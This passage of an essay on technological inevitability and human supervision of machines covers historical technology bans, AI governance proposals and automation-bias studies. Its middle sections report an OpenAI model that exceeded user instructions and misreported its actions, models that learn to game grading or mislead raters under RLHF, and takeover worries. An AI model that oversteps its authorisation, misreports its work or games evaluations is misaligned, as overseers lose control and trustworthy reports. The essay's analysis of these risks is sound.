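| Human cloning | Many countries ban it, and nobody has confirmed a birth | About 30 years since Dolly the sheep | Yes for having a child, no for copying a particular person |
| Textile machinery | Britain banned its export | 1774 to 1843, but ineffective by 1790 | Hand work, which was far slower |
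| Strong encryption | The United States limited exports and promoted a chip with government access | The chip failed in about three years; most export limits ended by 2000 | Weaker encryption |
| Firearms in Japan | The Tokugawa shoguns restricted gunmaking | About 250 years, from the early 1600s | Swords and bows, which were worse in battle |

Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test, because nothing else can do what they do. The record of invention supports them, since the United States had a bomb by 1945 and the Soviet Union by 1949. But only nine states have nuclear weapons today, while about thirty run nuclear power stations, and several of these, including Canada, Japan and South Korea, have the expertise and industry to build a bomb. Many of the states without nuclear weapons rely on American protection, so their restraint depends partly on the American arsenal. This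 does not explain every case, since Sweden gave up its weapons research around 1970 without a formal ally, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990.

Widespread restraint of this kind would be less of a safeguard with AI. Each country has to build or acquire its own bombs, but anyone with enough computers can copy and run a model whose files have leaked.

The authors set aside nuclear power because other fuels do the same job at a similar cost, and cloning because its benefits would take decades to appear. Both explanations are reasonable. A government that cloned its best physicists would wait about 25 years for the clones to start work, so governments have had little temptation to try it.

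The bans on exporting machinery and encryption were attempts to control who had a technology, not to refuse it. Britain used more textile machinery than anyone else and wanted to keep it from competitors. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 with the designs in his memory and had machines spinning there by the end of 1790. The American government also used strong encryption itself while trying to keep it from foreigners. (The essay describes this as "prosecuting developers", but Phil Zimmermann, the best-known target, was investigated for three years and never charged.) The failure of these bans is a warning to any country that hopes to keep advanced AI to itself, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if rivals all agreed to stop.

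Japan came closer to giving up a decisive weapon. Its armies used guns widely in the late 1500s, but after the Tokugawa family won the civil wars, it placed gunmaking under close control, and guns lost much of their military importance. Historians dispute how far this went, since villagers kept many guns to drive animals off their crops. The shoguns could restrict guns safely because they had beaten their rivals at home and kept foreign powers at a distance. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed quickly. Competitive pressure explains this history better than the usefulness of guns does, because guns were just as deadly during the long peace.

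### Whether the thesis can be tested

Barnett and colleagues first say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. By the end they claim only that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago calls their position unfalsifiable. If people refuse a technology, defenders of the position can always say afterwards that the advantage cannot have been decisive.

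This is a little harsh on the narrower claim, which researchers could test if they defined its terms in advance. For example, "quick" might mean that adopters pull ahead within ten years, and "no substitute" that the next best option costs at least twice as much. Researchers could then sort technologies by these rules before checking which ones people gave up. Leaving out nuclear power and cloning would be legitimate under such rules.

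But few cases would remain. None of the six involved all the leading powers trying together to give up something that offered each of them a quick and overwhelming advantage. Biological weapons come somewhat closer. The United States renounced them in 1969, and most states later joined a 1972 treaty banning them, but the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its programme after signing. American leaders also doubted the weapons' military value and had nuclear weapons to fall back on. The narrower claim has therefore hardly been tested, and history gives little support for certainty that a joint refusal of AI would fail, or that it would work.

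Maas also objects to dismissing the Aztecs' lack of carts as evidence against determinism on the ground that the Aztecs were not a truly technological civilization. He examines five possible standards for that label: the familiar trappings of civilization, lasting art, the welfare of the people, resilience, and contribution to the industrial revolution. He finds that none of them gives a defensible way to decide which societies qualify. If only societies with cities, roads and armies count as civilizations, for example, it is circular to report that all civilizations converged on them. Contribution to the industrial revolution is a more promising standard, but historians disagree about whether that revolution depended most on coal, printing, population or culture, and therefore about which earlier inventions led to it.

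Some technologies also leave more surviving evidence than others. In the second century the Kushan empire built wooden towers in what is now Peshawar that dwarfed almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down. Maas would admit evidence from every society, though he grants that recent ones probably teach us more about modern technology. His cases make it likely that past societies had more than one path open to them, but they are weaker evidence about whether a modern company or state can refuse what its competitors adopt.

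### Building the substitute

Barnett and colleagues concede that people can restrict a technology when something else works about as well for nearly the same price. Their opponents could therefore try to build such a substitute for fully autonomous AI.

Drago takes renewable energy as his example. Governments subsidised solar and wind power long before either could compete, and mass production then made them cheap. He wants investors to do the same for AI that makes people better at their work, and expects people who fear replacement to pay for it. Individual users outnumber companies, so developers who serve them would get more feedback and could improve their products faster. He admits that this may fail, and that it gets harder once automation has taken away many customers' incomes. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the world still burns vast quantities of coal, oil and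 gas even though solar power has become cheap.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to enforce the choice to refuse. They would refuse systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, such as a highly intelligent but narrow system for designing drugs, or a general assistant that works only under supervision. Governments would require companies to account for the computing power they use to train and run models, and would cap both uses. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be strictly liable for the harm that followed. Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips these systems need.

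If the room-cleaning argument is right, tools will lose to autonomous systems wherever customers can choose between them. Aguirre's caps would remove that choice, but the temptation to break them depends on how much better the forbidden systems are. If supervised tools provide 95% of the benefit, few companies will risk ruinous damages for the rest. If they provide 10%, governments will have to enforce the caps very strictly and may want to break them themselves. Nobody has measured this gap for AI in general, and the disagreement between Aguirre and Mechanize depends on it more than on any historical case.

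In March 2025, Aguirre could still write that existing systems lacked at least one of the three properties. A year later, according to Cotra, a general-purpose model could finish about half of the software tasks that take an expert twelve hours. Governments that adopted Aguirre's plan now might have to withdraw systems that companies already rely on, which is harder than banning systems nobody has built.

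### How long the option lasts

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if almost everyone agreed that restraint was necessary. AI chips are spreading to more countries, researchers are publishing ways to train models on computers in many places, and AI companies are racing to automate their own research. Nobody knows at what point control becomes impossible, so governments may recognize that point only after passing it.

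Holding back early therefore has value in itself, which *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses with a mathematical model. People learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting, but they cannot undo what they have developed. As a simple illustration, suppose that an invention is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 10%. Building it at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. If waiting a year would reveal whether the invention is safe but reduce its benefit to 90, people could build it only if it was safe, and the expected value would be 0.9 × 90 = 81. Waiting would gain them nothing if they learned nothing during the year.

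Whether waiting teaches anything is an open question. *Technology Speed Limits* argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them.

Delay can matter even if the outcome is fixed. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, compares how British colonies became independent. The empire could not have lasted, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Two routes to an automated economy could differ as much in the harm they cause.

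Rivals may also use the time to learn to cooperate. The stream in the Mechanize essay cannot do this, and the essay gives no reason why humanity's present lack of coordination should be permanent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. One lesson in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) is that rivals are unlikely to find a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. Yet in 1968 both superpowers signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep their own weapons and committed most other members to having none. They were still rivals, but they had found a narrower agreement that suited them both. Reaching it took 22 years, and there may be much less time to reach one on AI.

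### Expecting rivals to build it anyway

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that predictions that AI will inevitably transform society rest on judgments about history as well as on engineering. A forecaster has to decide whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technical progress will speed up, hold steady or stall. Past trends do not settle the question about progress. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics make a similar mistake. Theodore Modis, who believes that growth always levels off, fitted a curve to early internet adoption figures and expected adoption to stop at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

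Fisher and Severini go too far in suggesting that none of these questions has a scientific answer. AI systems have since taken over work that once needed expert mathematicians, which is evidence about what machines can do, however intelligence is defined. They are still right about the future course of progress.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines one text each from a group that fears extinction, an investor who wants faster progress, and a group concerned with present harms. It argues that all three camps, despite their disagreements, share a similar fatalism. They treat AI's path as largely fixed, which narrows the policies governments consider. The paper's evidence for this is mixed. The first group calls for an international halt and the third says that people can refuse harmful systems, and neither position would make sense if the path were fixed.

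Believing that a technology is inevitable can nevertheless help make it so. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. For example, a company might value a world where nobody builds such a system at 10, building one itself at 6, and being left behind at 0. If it puts the chance that its rivals will hold back at p, it expects 10p from holding back and 6 from building, so it holds back only if p is above 60%. If an essay convinces the company that its rivals are certain to build, it will build too, even though it would have preferred that nobody did.

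More modest forecasts or a credible promise from its rivals could change that company's decision, but would not sway a company that wants to build regardless of what its rivals do. The founders of Mechanize, who think full automation is desirable, appear to be in that position, and only a binding rule could make them stop.

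## From 1951: whether people can supervise machines faster than themselves

A company that builds a powerful machine only because it expects its rivals to build one may still intend to supervise it. If the supervision works, the company can take back the decisions it has delegated. But somebody has to notice that the machine is doing something wrong, understand the problem, and act before the harm becomes permanent. Between 1951 and 1965, three pioneers of computing gave different reasons for doubting that people could do this.

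### Turing and Wiener

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) argued that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. He described machines that would learn from experience. Once they got started, he thought, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

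Turing predicted that machines would take control because they would be more intelligent than people, but superior intelligence doesn't by itself give control. Finance ministers overrule economists who know far more than they do, and patients refuse operations their surgeons recommend. In another broadcast that year, Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". To support his prediction, one would have to explain why people would fail to do this in time.

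The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that people could interfere at any time with a machine they had made. He granted that they might eventually understand everything a machine did, but argued that this understanding could come long after the machine had finished.

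Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He can switch the factory off at any time, but he does not know that he needs to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles work but give the brain no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand.

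The damage a machine does before anyone stops it is roughly its speed multiplied by the time people take to notice, understand and respond. If a supervisor is out for half an hour, a clerk who makes one wrong payment a minute will make 30, while a program that makes 1,000 a second will make 1.8 million.

The American broker Knight Capital had an accident of this kind on August 1, 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, faulty software made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Engineers were able to intervene but lacked the information they needed, and in one attempted repair they made things worse by removing the new code from the servers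 where it was working correctly.

Knight still stopped the software that morning, so although delegating to it was disastrous, the firm had not given up control. People can also deliberately slow machines down. American stock exchanges normally halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. A firm that paused alone would lose business to faster rivals, but the halt applies to everyone.

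Speed would matter less if the machine always had the right goal. Wiener wrote that if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He expected armies to train machines for nuclear war on war games, since nobody could survive enough real nuclear wars to learn from them. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while destroying the country.

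Wiener also argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. This argument is weaker than his point about speed, because slaves have wishes of their own before anyone buys them, whereas whatever aims a machine has come from how people build and train it.

### Samuel's reply

Wiener's main example of a machine escaping its maker's control was a checkers program that could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Samuel disagreed, replying in *Science* in September 1960 that a machine "does not possess a will" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified, and that apart from occasional malfunctions,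 nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

This was a good description of his own program. Samuel had chosen winning as its goal, picked the board features it evaluated, and written the rule for adjusting their weights. Wiener accepted that the list of features was rigid, but pointed out that the tactics and the weighting could still surprise the programmer. The two men meant different things by control. Samuel was asking where a machine's goals come from, and Wiener was asking whether anyone can foresee what it will do and stop it. Knight Capital would have supported both arguments, because people had put every fault into the system and then could not keep up with it.

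The British statistician I. J. Good thought Samuel's position was already out of date. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the cliché about a computer doing only what its program tells it to do had "begun to wear thin". He suggested that people would say a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected this of machines that learn by reinforcement, in which rewards strengthen some behaviours and penalties weaken others.

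Samuel did not change his mind. In a review of an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) agreed that computers had overcome many of the limits Wiener had once found reassuring. But he called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

Modern AI models fit part of Samuel's account. They do not work by magic, and people supply the code, data and computing power that produce every output. But no programmer writes the rules behind a particular answer. The model acquires those rules in training, and it may then behave in ways that nobody intended or could have worked out from the instructions. Samuel's exception for malfunctions does not cover this, because the computer has executed every instruction correctly.

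### A model that exceeded its instructions

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found unintended behaviour of this kind. Reuters and other outlets reported that the company had designed the model to do more complex tasks without human help. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model could go beyond a user's instructions in tests and then fail to describe accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less lazy than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the tests found more deception than in its predecessor.

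OpenAI needed tests to discover the model's intentions, so these were not simply its programmers' intentions. The tests allowed staff to find the problem before customers had the model, and the company gave up a planned product because of it. This decision shows that a developer can still refuse to release a model, though OpenAI set the standard itself and could only act on faults that its tests revealed. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended. IANS found no evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra was involved.

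Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, thinks such problems could become far worse. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A high score is then only an imitation of the intended purpose, which is what Wiener warned about.

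Wen and colleagues (2024) tested a mild form of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human approval and gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on questions about a long text, and about 18 points more often on programming problems. The models were small by today's standards, and the experiment did not test whether a model would seek power. But it showed that training a model on people's ratings can make those ratings less reliable. Christiano's three-year forecast depends on much more, including how capable models become and whether developers keep catching the faults.

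### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave a more general reason to expect that people would fall behind. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage usually drop this condition, as Gizmodo points out, and also omit Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

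Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that it would all happen by 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century. His mechanism might still work, but it assumes, without a defense from him, that gains don't shrink much from one redesign to the next. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability on some scale, and each later one adds r times as much as the last. If r is 0.5, all the redesigns together add at most 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 points. If r is 1.1, the tenth redesign alone adds about 24 points and the total has no limit. A clever designer may also have to wait for new chips and experimental results.

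Part of the process Good described has begun. In January 2026 a spokesperson for Anthropic told *Fortune* that Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code, which includes the software for developing later versions of Claude. This figure doesn't measure how many of the decisions Claude made. In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They stayed involved in the rest, for example by checking what Claude had written. Models have improved since then, so the fraction may now be higher.

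Good's condition that the machine be docile is harder to meet than it sounds, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it and would have to trust its answers before they had another way to check them. An AI model that misreports its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, fails this condition on a small scale.

Good later explained why a power switch might not be enough. In a 1970 passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), he pointed out that the machine would be advising the people in charge of the switch, including on whom to appoint as its operators. This helps to close the gap in Turing's argument, because people could keep the formal right to switch a machine off and still depend on it for every reason to do so. But they would depend on it that much only if they had no other source of advice, and a government can arrange to have one.

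### How well people check machines

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied a more ordinary difficulty called *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine has not raised an alarm. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computerised aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed the aid in about 65% of cases.

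Expertise helps people catch a machine's mistakes, but not enough to make them reliable supervisors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

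Training people to use AI did not solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, and were free to ignore the advice and use ordinary medical references. One group received correct advice throughout and averaged 85%. The other group received advice with errors planted in three of the cases and averaged 73%.

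Shaw and Nave (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger group of 1,372 people across three experiments. Participants worked on reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 when it was wrong. In a later experiment, the researchers paid for correct answers and gave immediate feedback, but faulty advice still made people less accurate.

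These experiments probably exaggerate how much harm automation bias does in daily work, because the researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, tested a real system on about 106,000 women. Half had the usual screening, in which two radiologists examine each scan. For the other half, AI scored the scans for risk, sent most of them to a single radiologist and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%, with no significant increase in false alarms. The trial supports this particular way of combining people and machines, but it was not designed to measure how often radiologists caught the system's mistakes.

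Checking can also make results worse. Suppose a program gets 99% of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time overrules it whenever they disagree. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer corrects 90 of the program's 100 errors but introduces 990 new ones. Review improves accuracy only if reviewers can tell when they are more likely than the program to be right. In an analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both.

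Human checks therefore tend to become less valuable as machines improve, unless the person has information the machine lacks. A reviewer who rarely improves a decision may still be worth having, because someone must be able to notice when the whole system is pursuing the wrong goal. But noticing this depends on skills that people may lose or never acquire.

In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. In a randomised experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for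 those who worked without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an AI programmer.

Experienced programmers appear to supervise AI tools differently from beginners. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), an Anthropic study of its coding tool Claude Code, found that new users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the figure was over 40%. But these users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving every action. That may be a better use of their attention, since Anthropic has also reported that users approve 93% of the tool's permission requests. But this approach works only if a person can see the trouble and the tool is slow enough to interrupt,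 as Wiener warned.

### Legal duties to supervise

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. Worse, the policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes onto the official who signed off on the decision.

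Restrictions on purely automated decisions are especially easy to satisfy on paper, because an organization can add an official who approves everything. The European Union's top court partly closed this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that a German credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show, with evidence, that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This standard is demanding but achievable. An agency that only told its caseworkers to be careful would lack the evidence, but a hospital that wanted to use AI for breast screening could cite the Swedish trial.

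The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further than most of the rules Green examined. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The law names automation bias and requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

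The experiment with doctors in Pakistan is a reason to doubt that awareness will be enough, and a stop button only helps someone who knows when to press it. The Act also covers only certain uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Writing software is not one of them, so the duty would not normally apply to an AI company whose models write the code for their successors.

The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

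Weapons may leave even less time for a check. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an enemy missile. A British military inquiry found that the battery's crew had trained to recognise threats in general rather than to identify false alarms. The battery's crew supervised the system but had very little time and little reason to question what it showed them.

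On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the text only requires a person to approve each attack, a crew like the one in Kuwait could comply with it and still shoot down the wrong aircraft. To prevent that, the rules would also have to specify how much time the person must have and what information they must be able to check without relying on the weapon.

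## From 1954: whether technology follows its own logic

The French legal historian and sociologist Jacques Ellul (1964) argued in *The Technological Society* that modern societies had come to make most of their decisions by choosing the most efficient option. The French original came out in 1954, when hardly any organisation owned a computer. In such a society, an official with plenty of time and good information may still approve whatever a machine recommends, because it is the most efficient option and nobody in the office would defend a less efficient one.

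### Ellul's "technique"

By *technique* Ellul means all the methods that people have arrived at rationally and that are the most efficient available, in any field, at a given stage of development. Machines are only one kind. Propaganda, vocational guidance and the training of athletes also count. He thinks that technique directs itself, because of five features:

- *Automatic choice.* Once people can measure rival methods against one another, the most efficient one wins and they have nothing left to decide.
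- *Self-augmentation.* Thousands of people make small improvements, and each improvement makes others possible. Technique therefore grows without anyone directing it, and Ellul thought this growth was irreversible.
- *Unity.* Techniques depend on one another, so people cannot keep the good ones and drop the bad. For example, police who want to be sure of catching every criminal have to watch everybody.
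- *Universality.* Technique spreads to every country and every part of life.
- *Autonomy.* Moral and political objections do not change its course.

On Ellul's view, people lose their agency even while every decision-maker is still human. In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) quotes a passage in which Ellul calls a person who compares techniques "a device for recording effects and results". Such a person can only pick the technique that scores highest, and a machine could do the same, so replacing that person with software changes little. Ellul mentions "thinking machines" only briefly, as one more set of techniques for coping with the world that earlier techniques had made.

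The weak point is the word "efficient". A method is efficient only at producing a particular result, so somebody has to decide which result to count. Suppose one rota lets a hospital's surgeons perform 12 operations a day, while another allows 10 but leaves more time for aftercare. The first is more efficient if the hospital counts operations, but the second may be more efficient if it counts patients who recover.

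Ellul answers that people stop making this decision. As their means become more powerful, he writes, they lose sight of what the means were for, and will even sacrifice the comfort and hygiene that technique was supposed to bring. His examples are the scientists who lived in the desert at Los Alamos and the trainee astronauts in their experimental camps. These are poor evidence that people lose sight of their goals, since both groups put up with hardship for a goal they could easily have stated.

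Later events also count against Ellul. In 1960 a French magazine published forecasts by leading scientists for the year 2000, which he took seriously. The forecasts included routine trips to the Moon, wholly synthetic food and a ban on natural reproduction. Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, but nobody has since. Engineers knew how to go back, but the American government chose not to pay for it after beating the Soviet Union there.

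Governments have also withdrawn techniques that worked. Lead was a cheap and effective way to stop petrol engines knocking, yet country after country banned leaded petrol because it poisoned people. Algeria was the last to stop selling it, in 2021, about a century after chemists discovered the additive. In his later book *The Technological System*, Ellul added "absence of feedback" to his account, meaning that the system does not correct its own errors. Political objections did lead to a correction in this case, though it was very slow and depended on other ways of making good petrol.

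The book, which the American bomber Theodore Kaczynski later drew on, is less fatalistic than its reputation suggests. In the last chapter, Ellul calls it vanity to pretend that anyone can check or guide the technical world. But in his foreword to the American edition, he says his forecast would fail if there were a general war, if God intervened, or if enough people recognised the threat and were determined to assert their freedom. The last exception means that people could prevent the outcome, so it is not inevitable.

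### Winner and reverse adaptation

Winner makes a narrower claim that is easier to check. He describes *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. People usually suppose that they choose a goal, pick a tool for it, and then judge the result by the goal.

His best example is the American college entrance test. Computers could score multiple-choice answers but not essays, so the test did not measure writing, although nobody had decided that writing mattered less. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the test did not require it.

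Later events only partly support Winner. In 2005 the College Board added a compulsory essay to the SAT, which shows that people could restore the goal by changing the tool. But it made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most students in 2021.

Winner also applies the idea to large systems such as railways, oil companies and power networks. Their parts depend on one another, so a surprise anywhere can disrupt the whole, and managers try to control every source of surprise. Following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, he lists three ways for a large firm to escape the market: buying its suppliers, using its size to dictate prices, and signing long contracts. Firms can also guard against surprises by influencing the politicians who regulate them. Customers and voters are supposed to set the system's goals, but its managers see them as another source of uncertainty.

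He thinks people still direct technology, but with less control than is usually assumed. In one of his examples, someone who wants to telephone distant friends ends up needing a nationwide network, and so supports whatever the network requires. Yet in 1984, seven years after the book appeared, the American government broke up the company that ran most of that network, and people went on making calls. People could still change who controlled the network even though they depended on it.

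As a remedy, Winner proposed "epistemological Luddism", deliberately disconnecting some technologies for a while to find out what people had come to depend on. This comes close to directly testing whether a society has merely delegated its decisions.

### Who decided what a bicycle was for

Ellul and Winner mostly describe technology in general. In the 1980s, sociologists who studied particular inventions found that people disagreed about what the inventions were for. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) uses the bicycle as its example. Several quite different designs were serious rivals in the penny-farthing's day, although the usual story is that the penny-farthing steadily improved into the modern bicycle.

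The pedals of a penny-farthing turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider farther with each turn. A 56-inch wheel went about 176 inches. Athletic young men wanted speed, so makers built larger wheels for them. But a rider who hit a stone could fly over the handlebars, and women and older men saw the machine as dangerous. Other makers lowered the wheel and moved the saddle back for them. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 looks in hindsight like an ancestor of today's bicycles, but it failed commercially.

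A chain and gears eventually removed the conflict. If a 28-inch wheel turns twice for each turn of the pedals, it goes as far as a 56-inch wheel turning once. John Boyd Dunlop promoted the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not much care about. *Extraordinary Cycling*, a newspaper article from 1890, recalls the abuse that greeted the tyre and credits it with speeds that had seemed impossible a year earlier. That year, a rider using air tyres won every British championship for the new low bicycles.

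Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute "closure" and say that social groups bring it about. But the air tyre really was faster, and racing gave everyone the same measure of success. The choice of design was most open while riders wanted different things, and slower designs had little future once riders judged bicycles by who won races.

The bicycle study also gives little attention to power. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, complains that the theory leaves both the social groups and the wider society underdeveloped. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, accept that any design could have come out differently, but want more attention to the structures that let some groups impose their preferences. Power matters much more in the history of machine tools, where a single buyer had most of the money.

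### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools such as lathes and milling machines cut metal into parts, including the parts of other machines. Traditionally, a skilled machinist operated each tool with cranks and levers, judging the cut by sight, sound and feel. These tools were hard to automate because workshops used them to make small batches of many different parts, and an automatic machine needed new instructions for every job. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) describes two ways of supplying those instructions.

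General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed *record-playback* in 1946 and 1947. The machine's instructions came from the skill of a machinist, who made one part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine then repeated those movements from the tape.

Under *numerical control*, a machine tool followed instructions prepared in an office. Staff turned the engineer's drawing into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool, and finally into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. The idea came from John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan as a subcontractor to the US Air Force. He sold it to the Air Force in 1949 and hired engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop it. Few of these engineers had worked as machinists. They assumed they could easily reproduce a machinist's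 skill but soon found they could not.

MIT demonstrated a working machine in 1952, but by 1953 only one company had thought it worth investing its own money in the technology. In 1955 the promoters got the Air Force to change its budget for stockpiling machine tools to buy numerically controlled ones instead of an older type. Only one complete machine existed at the time, in the MIT laboratory. The Air Force paid for more than 100 machines to go into contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use them. It spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959.

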